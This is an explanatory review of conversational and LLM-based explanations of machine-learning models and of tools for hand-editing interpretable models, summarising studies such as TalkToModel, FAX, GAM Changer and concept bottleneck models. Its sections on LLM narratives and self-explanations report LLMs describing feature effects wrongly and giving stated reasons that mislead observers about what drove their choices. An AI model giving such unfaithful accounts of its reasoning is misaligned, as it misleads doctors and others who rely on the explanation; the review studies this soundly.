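People who read an explanation of a model often have further questions. A doctor who learns that weight raised a patient's predicted risk of diabetes may want to know whether weight matters as much for patients over 60, or what the model would predict if this patient lost ten kilos. A fixed chart shows neither, so researchers have built programs that let people ask about a model in ordinary language. Early versions filled in prepared sentences. Newer ones use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write the answers, which makes the answers more fluent but also introduces mistakes.

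### What 26 practitioners disliked about their tools

In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people who already used explanation tools in their work. Fourteen were doctors who also did research and used the tools to understand models that diagnose diseases. The other 12 were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals.

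All 26 had used feature attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP. They looked at the top five to eight features, and 21 also checked whether certain features raised or lowered the output. Eleven understood the technical details of LIME, but nobody understood the inner workings of any other method.

| Complaint about existing explanations | Participants, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| No way to hold a conversation with them | 25 |
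| No way to follow up on them | 24 |
| No way to know how accurate they are | 24 |
| No way to ask one's own questions | 23 |
| Too few explanations for subgroups | 21 |

A subgroup explanation describes how a model treats a set of people, such as women over 65, so it is narrower than a global explanation and broader than a local one. Better conversation alone would not satisfy the people who worried about the accuracy of explanations, one of whom said, "I constantly struggle with worrying about using an incorrect explanation".

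Participants imagined asking a model about its output as they would ask a colleague about a diagnosis. Of the 26 participants, 24 no longer wanted to write code to get explanations, and 17 wanted the software to choose the explanation method. Leaving the choice to the software is reasonable for people who don't know how the methods work, but it makes them more dependent on a choice they can't judge.

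Twenty-four participants brought up conversation before the interviewers did, so they probably did want to question models that way. But the sample was small, the participants already used such tools, and they were reporting preferences. The doctors were also studying models as researchers and had more time for questions than the intensive care clinicians in Toronto.

### One question and one follow-up

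Three of the same researchers helped to build TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, describe. It works with any model that classifies rows of a table. In a sample conversation about a diabetes model, the user asks how important body mass index (BMI) is for the predictions on patients over 30. The program does the following:

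1. **It translates the question into a command.** A small language model turns the question into something like "filter age greater than 30 and important bmi". The program lets the language model choose only words that can come next in a valid command.
2. **It computes several explanations.** It selects the patients over 30 and runs SHAP and four versions of LIME.
3. **It checks which explanation is most faithful.** It makes small random changes to the features that each explanation ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves. It keeps the explanation whose top features move the prediction most.
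4. **It fills in a prepared sentence.** The reply states that BMI has an average rank of 2.86 among the eight features, where 1 is the most important, and is "highly important" overall.

The score in the third step is

faithfulness = Σₖ average of | *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with its top *k* features altered) |

Here *f* is the diabetes model, *x* is a patient, and *k* runs from 1 to half the number of features, which is 4 in this case. Suppose SHAP ranks glucose first and LIME ranks age first. If small changes to glucose move the predicted probability by 0.08 on average, and small changes to age move it by 0.03, SHAP scores higher for *k* = 1.

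The user then asks which two features are more important than BMI "for these people". To identify "these people", the language model includes a command that retrieves the last filter from the conversation, which was age over 30. The program finds that the top two features for those patients are glucose and the pedigree function, a measure of family history.

The user can also ask what would happen if everyone in this group had a BMI 10 points higher. The program changes the BMI figures and reruns the diabetes model. The share of patients over 30 whom the model predicts to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. This answer needs no faithfulness check, because it comes directly from the model.

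TalkToModel does most of what the practitioners wanted. It accepts follow-up questions, handles subgroups and usually replies within two seconds. It does less for those who wanted to know how accurate an explanation was. It picks the best of five explanations, but the best may still be poor, and the replies in the sample conversation don't include its accuracy score.

The translation can also go wrong. The best language model produced exactly the right command for 64% to 77% of test questions across three datasets. A wrong command can return a correct answer to a different question from the one the user asked. The prepared replies repeat the filter, as in "for data with age greater than 30", so an attentive user can notice the mistake.

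### A faster way to look things up

Slack and colleagues tested the program on 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Each person answered ten multiple-choice questions about the diabetes model, five with TalkToModel and five with a popular dashboard that offered similar information through menus and charts. The researchers randomized the order. Participants could also choose "could not determine."

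| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Professionals: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Professionals: correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |

The healthcare workers answered about 49% of the questions correctly with the dashboard and 79% with TalkToModel, with unanswered questions counted as failures. The median time per question was 159 seconds with the dashboard and 76 with TalkToModel. Among the healthcare workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard in future, compared with 54% of the professionals. One professional preferred to look at the data himself rather than get an answer within seconds.

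A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for the prediction about patient 49. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the top features, which required them to open the right tab, select the right patients and sort the list. The study therefore shows that conversation is a much better way than a dashboard to look up facts about a model. It did not test whether looking up these facts helped people make better decisions or notice faults in the model.

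### More conversation, more over-reliance

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) did test decisions, by asking 306 people to judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with predictions from a model that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the predictions. The other groups also had a dashboard or one of three chat programs, all of which offered the same five kinds of explanation. Two of the chat programs used prepared buttons and replies, and one of these steered people towards the features they had relied on in their first decision. In the third, people typed freely, and GPT-4 chose the explanations and wrote the replies.

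| What people had besides the prediction | Correct decisions | Kept their own answer when they were right and the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% |
| Chat with prepared replies | 67% | 23% |
| Prepared chat about their own reasons | 64% | 26% |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 63% | 11% |

The differences in correct decisions could be due to chance, but those in the last column are too large for that. Every kind of explanation made people more likely to abandon a correct answer, and GPT-4 users did so significantly more often than dashboard users. GPT-4 users also spent the longest on the study, an average of 62 minutes against 34 for dashboard users, so haste doesn't explain the result. The chat about people's own reasons drew on Miller's idea of evaluative AI, but had no measurable benefit over the ordinary prepared chat.

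He and colleagues also asked people which three features had mattered most to their decisions, and compared the answers with SHAP's ranking. The GPT-4 group's answers matched the ranking worst. This is a rough measure of understanding, since someone may know what a model relies on and still choose to rely on something else. The researchers suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which a smooth explanation makes people think they understand more than they do.

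Other studies are more favourable to LLM-written explanations. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), people who read an LLM's account of a credit decision answered comprehension questions correctly more often than people who saw only the SHAP values. Over 90% of the general audience found such accounts convincing. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that adding an LLM's text to explanation charts raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26. The comprehension results are better evidence of understanding than these self-ratings, and they suggest that text can help people read a chart they would otherwise misread.

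Understanding the chart doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports an experiment in which 320 people judged whether students would pass a course or whether adults had high incomes. Written explanations, even neutrally worded ones, made people follow the predictions more but did not improve their accuracy. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance any further, and they slowed people down. Participants learned the right answer after every case. Berger and colleagues had suggested that such feedback might help people learn from explanations, but it did not here.

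### Mistakes in the retelling

An LLM that puts SHAP values into words can get them wrong. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) measured how often this happens in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They trained models on four datasets about loans, jobs and education, and took 100 unfavourable predictions from each. They gave five LLMs each person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP values, and had each LLM write an explanation addressed to that person. They then checked whether the explanation gave the features' values, direction of influence and order correctly.

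| LLM | Values correct | Direction correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

When the text was wrong about whether a feature had helped or hurt the person, 86% of the time it presented a helpful feature as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such errors plausible falsehoods. For example, in the German loan data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour. That sounds wrong, and GPT-4o mini never described it correctly. Another LLM told students who had never failed a class about their past "challenges".

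These mistakes can affect some groups more than others. In data on Saudi employees, one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men were in this range. As a result, the LLM correctly said whether the most important feature helped or hurt for 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding the employees' sex from the LLM would not solve this, because the error depends on their experience.

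Claude Sonnet 4.6 made few factual errors, but its explanations of law school rejections differed by group. For non-white applicants, 38% of the explanations included a disclaimer that race and gender had played no part, compared with 12% for white applicants. Explanations were limited to 250 words, and those with the disclaimer covered fewer of the applicant's other features. Leaving race and gender out of the LLM's instructions removed nearly all of these disclaimers.

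A plausible falsehood is especially harmful when someone is looking for faults in a model. The pneumonia model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, and a doctor could spot the mistake because it looked absurd. An LLM that tends to replace surprising facts with plausible claims might write that asthma had raised the patient's risk, and the doctor would then see nothing wrong.

Software can catch many of these errors, because the SHAP values are available for comparison. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a program that extracts each feature's value, direction and rank from the text, compares them with the SHAP values, and sends a list of mismatches back for revision. This check shows only that the text agrees with the SHAP values, which may not accurately describe the model.

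### Checking the explanation against the model

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) describe FAX, a system that tests an LLM's explanation of a model on the model itself. They tried it on three models that play Crafter, a computer game about gathering materials and surviving. Suppose the LLM drafts an explanation that a model made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX removes the iron from the game and runs the model again. If the model still makes the pickaxe, FAX deletes or rewrites the claim.

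To measure faithfulness, a separate step used each explanation to derive five predictions about what the model would do in a slightly different situation, then ran the model and counted how many were correct. An LLM that used explanation tools without checking its claims scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency but only 0.17 for faithfulness. With FAX's tests, faithfulness rose to 0.46. When the LLM only reflected on its draft and rewrote it, faithfulness was 0.18, so the improvement came from running the model.

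Even with the tests, more than half of the predictions failed. FAX also processed about two and a half times as much text per question as the same system without checks, and no people took part in the evaluation.

The researchers also compared FAX with TalkToModel on the diabetes, loan and COMPAS data, where random guessing would score 0.5. FAX scored 0.70 and TalkToModel 0.65, but an LLM with no access to the model or any explanation tools scored 0.74. It could infer from general knowledge that high glucose would raise a diabetes prediction. When the researchers removed each model's most important feature and retrained the model, the unaided LLM's score fell, while FAX's stayed about the same. An explanation based only on general knowledge can therefore be right about an ordinary model, but it is likely to be wrong about one that has learned something unusual.

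### When the language model makes the prediction

So far, the LLM has described a separate model. A hospital or bank could instead give a patient's or applicant's details directly to an LLM, ask for a prediction, and then ask for its reasons. Researchers call the stated reasons a self-explanation. The LLM has no SHAP values to describe. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that an LLM generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without any record of how it made the prediction.

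One way to test an LLM's self-explanations is to compare its stated reasons with its SHAP values. AlMarri (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, found that the two often disagreed when LLMs predicted loan defaults. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) gives cases in which an LLM stated that a feature raised its prediction but the SHAP values indicated that the feature lowered it. These disagreements are a reason for caution about self-explanations, but SHAP depends on its own assumptions, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the self-explanation is wrong.

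Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoided this problem by asking whether an LLM's reasons help an observer predict what it will do next. For heart disease, the test works like this:

1. The researchers describe a patient to the LLM and record its prediction and its explanation.
2. They find another patient in the data who differs in no more than two features, such as age.
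3. A second LLM, the observer, sees the first prediction but not the explanation, and guesses what the first LLM will predict for the new patient.
4. The observer guesses again after reading the explanation.
5. The researchers ask the first LLM about the new patient and check both guesses.

If the explanation names age as the deciding factor and the new patient is much younger, the observer should expect a different prediction. The researchers repeated this for 7,000 pairs of cases, with 18 LLMs giving explanations and five acting as observers. They calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

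gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise the observers' accuracy from 75% to 82%, the gain is 0.07 / 0.25, or 28%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. An LLM's own explanations helped more than explanations from other LLMs, even stronger LLMs, that had made the same prediction. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information about the LLM that an outsider could not guess.

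But in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the LLM, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong answer. In one case, a self-driving car had to hit either four men straight ahead or four women in the other lane. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, citing the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A doctor who reads a single self-explanation can't tell whether it is misleading.

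The evidence on whether larger LLMs explain themselves better is mixed. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), LLMs had to edit an input so that their own prediction would change. With each doubling in model size, the edits worked 12 percentage points more often. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend in two families of open models, but no clear trend among the leading commercial ones.

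Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested reasons of the form "something is missing". In one example, an LLM had to choose a film from six short profiles, and it rejected one, giving as its reason that the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death, the LLM switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length didn't change its choice.

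Across many such cases, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did in one group of three small LLMs, but not reliably in another. In about a third of the rejections that named a specific gap, the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. A person who receives such a reason can check for this error by reading the profile.

Testing whether a reason affected the output takes more care. A doctor could change the patient's age and ask the LLM again, as TalkToModel's users can with a "what if" question. But *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that an LLM may give different answers to the same question, and that removing a comma can change its output. So the doctor would need to repeat the original question several times before concluding that the change in age had changed the answer.

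## Sepsis and pneumonia: physicians who edited the model

A doctor who examines a model may discover that it treats asthma as a sign of low risk, but she needs a different kind of tool to correct it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a free program for editing generalized additive models by hand. Two physicians on the team used it to edit a model of sepsis in children and the pneumonia model that Caruana had published in 2015. They could make each change within minutes, but showing that a change was right is much harder.

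### Redrawing part of a curve

An additive model stores each shape function as a table. The table divides the feature's values into narrow ranges, called bins, and gives each bin a score in log-odds. A user can edit the model by replacing some of these scores, without retraining it.

GAM Changer draws the table as a graph in a web browser. The user selects a stretch of the curve and can then:

- drag it up or down
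- interpolate, which draws a straight line between its two ends
- flatten it to the score at its left end, its right end or its average
- delete it, which sets the scores to zero, the feature's average contribution
- force it to rise, or to fall, all the way along

The last tool uses isotonic regression, a method for finding the rising curve closest to the original. If *s*ₖ is the original score of bin *k* and *w*ₖ is the number of patients in it, the method looks for new scores *g*ₖ that minimise

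Σ *w*ₖ × (*g*ₖ − *s*ₖ)², with *g*₁ ≤ *g*₂ ≤ *g*₃ and so on

The program finds neighbouring bins whose scores are in the wrong order, replaces both scores with their weighted average, and repeats this until no score is lower than the one before it. An invented example with four bins shows how the result differs from interpolation.

| Bin | Patients | Original score | Interpolated | Isotonic regression |
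|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Only bins 2 and 3 are out of order, so isotonic regression changes only those two. Their average is 0.35, closer to 0.30 than to 0.50 because bin 3 has more patients. Interpolation does not use the scores in the middle.

Wang and colleagues worried that such an easy tool would encourage careless edits, so they added several safeguards. After each edit, the program recalculates the model's accuracy and its counts of false alarms and missed cases, either for all the loaded patients, for those in the selected stretch, or for a subgroup such as women. It also lists the features on which the affected patients differ most from everyone else. The program saves every edit with the time and a note of the reason, and users can undo any edit. They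 must review and confirm all their edits before saving the model.

### Smoothing the risk of sepsis

The sepsis model was built from the records of 26,564 children at a large hospital. Its features were age, six measurements such as temperature and blood pressure, and 83 keywords, such as "fever" or "fall", from the note on why the child had come in. It had an AUC of 0.865. A physician loaded the model and the records of 5,000 of the children into GAM Changer. Before making each edit, the physician discussed it with three researchers on a video call.

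The physician expected the temperature curve to be U-shaped, because both a high fever and a very low temperature can be signs of sepsis. It was, but three parts of it looked wrong.

| Temperature | What the model had learned | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| 95 to 96.5°F | A peak in risk at about 96°F | Interpolated |
| 103 to 104°F | A dip in an otherwise level stretch | Flattened |
| 104 to 105.5°F | Several small dips | Forced to rise |

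The physician knew of no reason why a child at 96°F should be in more danger than one at 95°F. The dip at 103 to 104°F may have come from the way doctors treat fever. They often give a child medicine and wait to see whether the fever drops, so any treatment for sepsis may start too late to be counted in the model's records. Children in this range would then look healthier than they were. The physician most feared that a child might die because his temperature fell into one of these dips and the model raised no alarm.

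Breathing rate needed a more careful edit. The predicted risk went up and down among children breathing 7 to 40 times a minute above normal for their age. Interpolation would have removed these bumps, but also a level stretch between 8 and 28. Many children in that range have asthma or bronchiolitis, a lung infection, and don't need treatment for sepsis. The physician therefore chose isotonic regression, which kept most of the level stretch.

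For blood pressure, the physician accepted more false alarms. The model's predicted risk peaked at 15 points below normal and then fell as blood pressure dropped further. Many of the lowest readings were probably measurement errors, and only 19 of the 5,000 children were more than 20 points below normal. The physician raised the predicted risk for all readings below the peak to the peak level anyway, because missing a case of sepsis is worse than checking a healthy child. Wang and colleagues note that they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening differently, since false alarms do more harm there.

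Such an edit reflects both medical knowledge and a judgement about which mistakes are worse. A hospital could also miss fewer cases by lowering the score at which the alarm sounds, which would leave the curves as estimates of risk. But a lower threshold would add false alarms among all the children, while the edit affects only those with very low readings. Either way, the hospital would have to monitor the total number of false alarms.

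### Very old patients, and asthma

A machine-learning researcher edited the pneumonia model after discussing the changes with a physician and two other researchers. The model's predicted probability of death rose by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87. The team feared that patients just under 87 might miss out on care, so they interpolated the curve from 81 to 87.

The edit raised the scores of patients aged 82 to 86, but the jump alone does not show whether the scores before or after it are wrong. Caruana had wondered in 2015 whether doctors treated patients over 85 differently. If they treated them less intensively, the high scores above 86 partly reflect worse care, and a better edit might lower those scores.

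The predicted risk fell after age 100 to about that of someone 30 years younger. The drop may have been chance, since few patients were that old, or people who live that long may be unusually robust. The physicians had no good evidence that these patients were safer and did not want to risk denying them care, so the team gave them the same score as slightly younger patients.

This edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two of the 5,000 patients loaded. Both had survived, but the model now classified them as likely to die. Only 28 of the loaded patients were in the edited stretch, so the two errors affected 7% of them. The program also showed that most of the 28 were women.

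Finally, the team deleted the effect of asthma, which gave asthmatics the average score for that feature. The edit was cautious because asthma may well make pneumonia more dangerous, but the team could not tell from the records by how much.

### Data scientists who were already editing

Wang and colleagues also tested GAM Changer with seven data scientists. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media. Each spent about an hour editing a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan.

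All seven had seen strange patterns in their own models, and most had ways to remove them. One dropped features whose curves physicians thought were wrong. Another trained many versions of a model and picked an accurate one with the expected trends. A third had written software to smooth the curves, and found that this made models more accurate in use. Two worked under the American rules on reasons for refusing credit, and had to remove patterns that would have made no sense to applicants.

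An edit made for this purpose can keep the lender's reasons truthful, because it changes the model as well as the explanation. But it may remove a true pattern only because the pattern is awkward to explain on the phone.

The seven participants gave the tool an average of 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use, and all of them gave it full marks for enjoyment. They had volunteered through the website of a software package for additive models, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most data scientists. The study did not test whether their edits improved the model.

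The physicians disagreed about when to edit. One thought it more "objective" to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern. Another liked the tool for fixing obvious errors but worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

Their edits to one curve show why this is a concern. The loan model predicted that people with almost no debt were slightly less likely to repay than people with a little. Five participants thought this made sense, because people with no debt may have no experience of repaying any. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway, one arguing that other features would reflect inexperience and the other not wanting to punish people for having no debt. A third wanted to ask finance experts first, and a fourth kept the pattern but smoothed out some bumps.

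Choosing among retrained models can impose an opinion just as editing a model does. Someone who trains 20 models and keeps the one with the expected curves leaves less evidence of that opinion than a saved list of edits would. Retraining does at least limit the choice to models that the algorithm can produce from the data.

Developers can also state their expectations before training. *ParamBoost* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026) describes an additive model whose developer can require a curve to be smooth, to rise or fall throughout, or to bend in only one direction. The algorithm then fits the best curves that obey these rules, but the developer still has to decide which rules are right.

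### Why a test set can't show that an edit is right

The asthmatics in the test data also received intensive care, so deleting the asthma effect makes the model less accurate on them. A careless edit would lower accuracy too, so the drop doesn't show whether the edit was a mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore treat test accuracy as a secondary measure, useful mainly as a warning of accidental damage.

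An earthquake model shows how large the drop can be. In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) trained an additive model on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake to predict lateral spreading, in which shaking makes wet ground slide sideways. In the model, very shallow groundwater lowered the predicted chance of spreading, which contradicts the physics. Only 21 training sites had such shallow groundwater, and the ground had spread at two of them. The researchers replaced the groundwater curve and two others with curves that fitted their knowledge.

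| On the test sites | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| False alarms, share of all sites | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Missed cases, share of all sites | 13.2% | 12.8% |

The edits corrected 56 predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong. One of the 109 was for a site near a river, where the ground had shaken hard but had not spread. The original model predicted this correctly, but it treated the combination of strong shaking and a nearby river as strong evidence against spreading, which made no physical sense. The edited model treated the same combination as strong evidence for spreading, and its prediction was wrong.

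Hsiao and colleagues suspect that the soil at such sites resisted spreading. The model had no data on soil, so it used other features as a substitute. They consider the loss of accuracy acceptable because the edited model's reasons are physically consistent. The case for editing is weaker here than in the asthma example, because a misleading pattern is most dangerous when acting on the prediction changes whatever caused the pattern. A hospital that sends asthmatics home because of a model takes away the treatment that made them look safe. The soil in Christchurch will be much the same in the next earthquake, so the original model may still give better predictions there, though perhaps not in another city.

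Better evidence for an edit has to come from somewhere the original pattern might not hold:

- **Other places.** A pneumonia model could face records from hospitals that did not send asthmatics straight to intensive care, and an earthquake model could face a different earthquake.
- **Records of treatment.** Researchers could compare asthmatics with other patients who received similar care. This is difficult because doctors give more care to people who look sicker, often for reasons that nobody writes down.
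- **A silent trial.** A hospital could run both versions without acting on either, and ask doctors to review the patients on whom they disagree.
- **A randomised trial.** Some wards would use the edited model and others the original or none, although it would be unethical to include an original known to be dangerous.

There are too few patients over 100 for any of these to reveal much about them, so a hospital has to rely on medical knowledge and decide which mistake it would rather make.

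Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance there. The model was trained to predict treatment for sepsis, not sepsis itself (although the paper labels the scores as the risk of dying from it). If a doctor treats a child because of an alarm, the prediction comes true whether or not the child had sepsis. To evaluate the model, the hospital would therefore need a separate measure of sepsis, such as laboratory evidence of infection.

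Editors can also fit a model too closely to the cases they have looked at. In *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025) edited a model that detects overshooting tops, which are bulges of cloud that rise above a thunderstorm and can signal severe weather. Too much fine-tuning made its performance worse. They advise making the first edits with the training data alone, then checking them on other data, and never making a major change because of a single image.

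Their model also shows the risk of removing every pattern that looks odd. It counted dark, rough patches of cloud as signs of a storm, although bright cloud is normally the better sign. When the researchers checked the images, they found that these patches included shadows cast by the overshooting tops, so they kept the pattern. They could not measure exactly how well the edited model worked, because their labels marked storm activity in general, not overshooting tops.

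### Effects that remain after deletion

Deleting a curve removes only the effect stored in that curve. Suppose many asthmatics in the pneumonia records also had wheezing noted on arrival, and doctors sent wheezing patients to intensive care too. The training algorithm might then give −0.3 to asthma and −0.2 to wheezing. After an editor deletes the asthma curve, a wheezing asthmatic still gets −0.2 from the wheezing curve, for a pattern the editor meant to remove.

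Dropping asthma from the data and retraining could make this worse. The data would still contain few deaths among these patients, so the algorithm might now give wheezing a score of −0.4. Editing the model without retraining at least leaves the other curves unchanged. Imposing rules during training carries a similar risk, because the algorithm can partly compensate for a restricted curve by changing the curves of related features.

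A deleted effect can also remain in the terms for pairs of features. In the earthquake model, shallow groundwater lowered the predicted risk through its own curve and again through a term that combined it with strong shaking. Hsiao and colleagues therefore edited three of the ten pair terms too. In the groundwater and shaking term, they replaced about 12% of the grid, choosing the cells that differed most from what they expected.

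GAM Changer lists the features on which the affected patients differ, which gives an editor some idea of where else to look. A more direct check is to compare the edited model's predictions for real asthmatics with those for similar patients without asthma. If the model still predicts a lower risk for the asthmatics, some other term is probably lowering it.

### Can a language model find what to edit?

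The pneumonia model has 46 features, and a doctor may not have time to study every graph. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) reports early experiments in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read the graphs of additive models and answered questions about them. The answers were reasonably good but not guaranteed to be true.

Two years later, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reported a stricter test. The researchers planted flaws in 24 clinical models and had an LLM look for them when it could only send inputs and see the outputs. The LLM found the flaw in 96% of runs and nearly always listed it first. A script written for the purpose also found nearly all the flaws.

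The LLM was much worse at identifying which surprising patterns were true of patients. Only about one in nine of the unexpected relationships it reported held up in later patients, twice the rate for random pairs of features. Checking the relationships against the training data beforehand raised this to a third. An LLM can produce a useful list of relationships to investigate, but that list is not a good enough reason to change a model. A check against the training data also would not expose a pattern like the asthma one, because that pattern is really in the data.

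### Does control make people accept a model?

One of the data scientists expected editing to increase trust in models. Experiments on a simpler kind of control, in which people adjust a model's outputs rather than its curves, suggest this is right. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how 20 students had ranked on a maths test, and offered a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, or rely on their own judgment.

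When people couldn't change the model's predictions, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles. In a later experiment with 816 people, Dietvorst and colleagues found that the size of the permitted change hardly mattered. About 71% chose the model when they could adjust it by 10 or by 5 percentiles, and 68% when they could adjust it by only 2, compared with 47% when they couldn't adjust it. People's adjustments often made individual predictions worse, but those allowed to adjust did better overall because more of them used the model.

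Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with 280 people, using an additive model that predicted bicycle rentals. Letting people adjust the predictions raised the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%. Showing them the model's curves had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

This is useful if the model is good. But if a change of 2 percentiles is enough to make people accept a model, their acceptance doesn't show that they have corrected anything. In another experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could adjust the predictions lost less confidence when they learned how large the errors had been. A physician who has edited a few curves may likewise become too forgiving of the rest of the model.

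Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) found in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* that editing a model can also teach people how it works. In explanatory debugging, a program shows the reasons for a prediction, and the user corrects the program by changing those reasons. Their program sorted messages about hockey from messages about baseball, starting with only ten labelled examples. It showed each word it used as a pair of bars, one for each sport. Dragging up the hockey bar for "Canadian" made the program behave as if it had seen the word more often in hockey messages.

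The researchers gave 77 people half an hour to improve the program. Forty could see and change the words it used, while the other 37 could only label more messages. The first group scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked. Their versions also sorted messages better, with an average F1 score of 0.85 against 0.77. (F1 combines the share of a program's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) Part of this advantage may have come from using more words, since their final versions used about 36 and the others always used ten.

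The result reversed when the researchers let both groups' versions use every word in the labelled messages. The people who could only label had labelled an average of 182 messages each, compared with 47 in the other group. Their versions now scored 0.94, against 0.87 for the other group's. When anyone can quickly supply the right answers, more examples may help more than edits, but more records from the same hospitals would not have corrected the asthma pattern.

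## Knee X-rays: reading and correcting concepts inside a neural network

A physician can redraw a feature's curve in an additive model, but a neural network that grades X-rays has no such curves. A radiologist may still want to know whether the network found a bone spur, or what grade it would give if there were none. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks designed for such questions. A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts that experts have chosen, then predicts the grade from those estimates alone.

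### From image to concepts to grade

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 records from 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at risk of it. Each record covered one knee at one visit. Radiologists had graded the severity from 0 to 4, and the researchers merged the two lowest grades to give a scale from 0 to 3. They used ten concepts, each describing bone spurs, bone hardening or a narrowed joint space in one part of the knee.

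The model has the form

ŷ = *f*(*g*(*x*))

Here *x* is the X-ray, *g* is an image network that turns it into ten concept scores, *f* is a second stage that turns the scores into a grade, and ŷ is the predicted grade. To make *g*, the researchers took an ordinary image network, gave one of its layers exactly ten outputs, and trained each output to match one concept. They compared three ways of training the two stages:

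1. In independent training, *g* learns to predict the radiologists' concept labels from the X-rays, while *f* learns to predict the grade from those same labels.
2. In sequential training, *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from *g*'s scores, including its mistakes.
3. In joint training, both stages learn at once.

Joint training minimises, over all the training X-rays, the sum of

*L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ Σ *L*(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ)

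where *L* measures error, *y* is the true grade and *c*ⱼ is the radiologist's label for concept *j*. A large λ keeps the scores close to the labels. With a small λ, the scores can drift away from the labels if that improves the grades.

### Correcting a score

Suppose the second stage of a simplified model is

severity = 0.5 × bone spurs + 0.8 × joint-space narrowing + 0.2 × bone hardening

For one knee, the network gives scores of 1, 0 and 1, so the severity is 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7. The radiologist sees that the joint space has clearly narrowed and changes that score from 0 to 2, which raises the severity to 0.5 + 1.6 + 0.2 = 2.3. She has corrected only something she can see in the image, and the formula calculates the effect on severity. She can also ask "what if" questions, such as what the severity would be without the bone spurs (1.8).

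The second stage of Koh's knee model was a small three-layer network, so a radiologist could change a score and see the new grade, but she could not read off a fixed weight for each concept. When the researchers tried a weighted sum instead, they found that corrections improved the grades less, and they did not know why.

### Accuracy with and without corrections

The researchers measured error in the knee grades with root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. They also trained models to identify 200 bird species from photographs using 112 concepts, such as wing colour.

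| Model | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |

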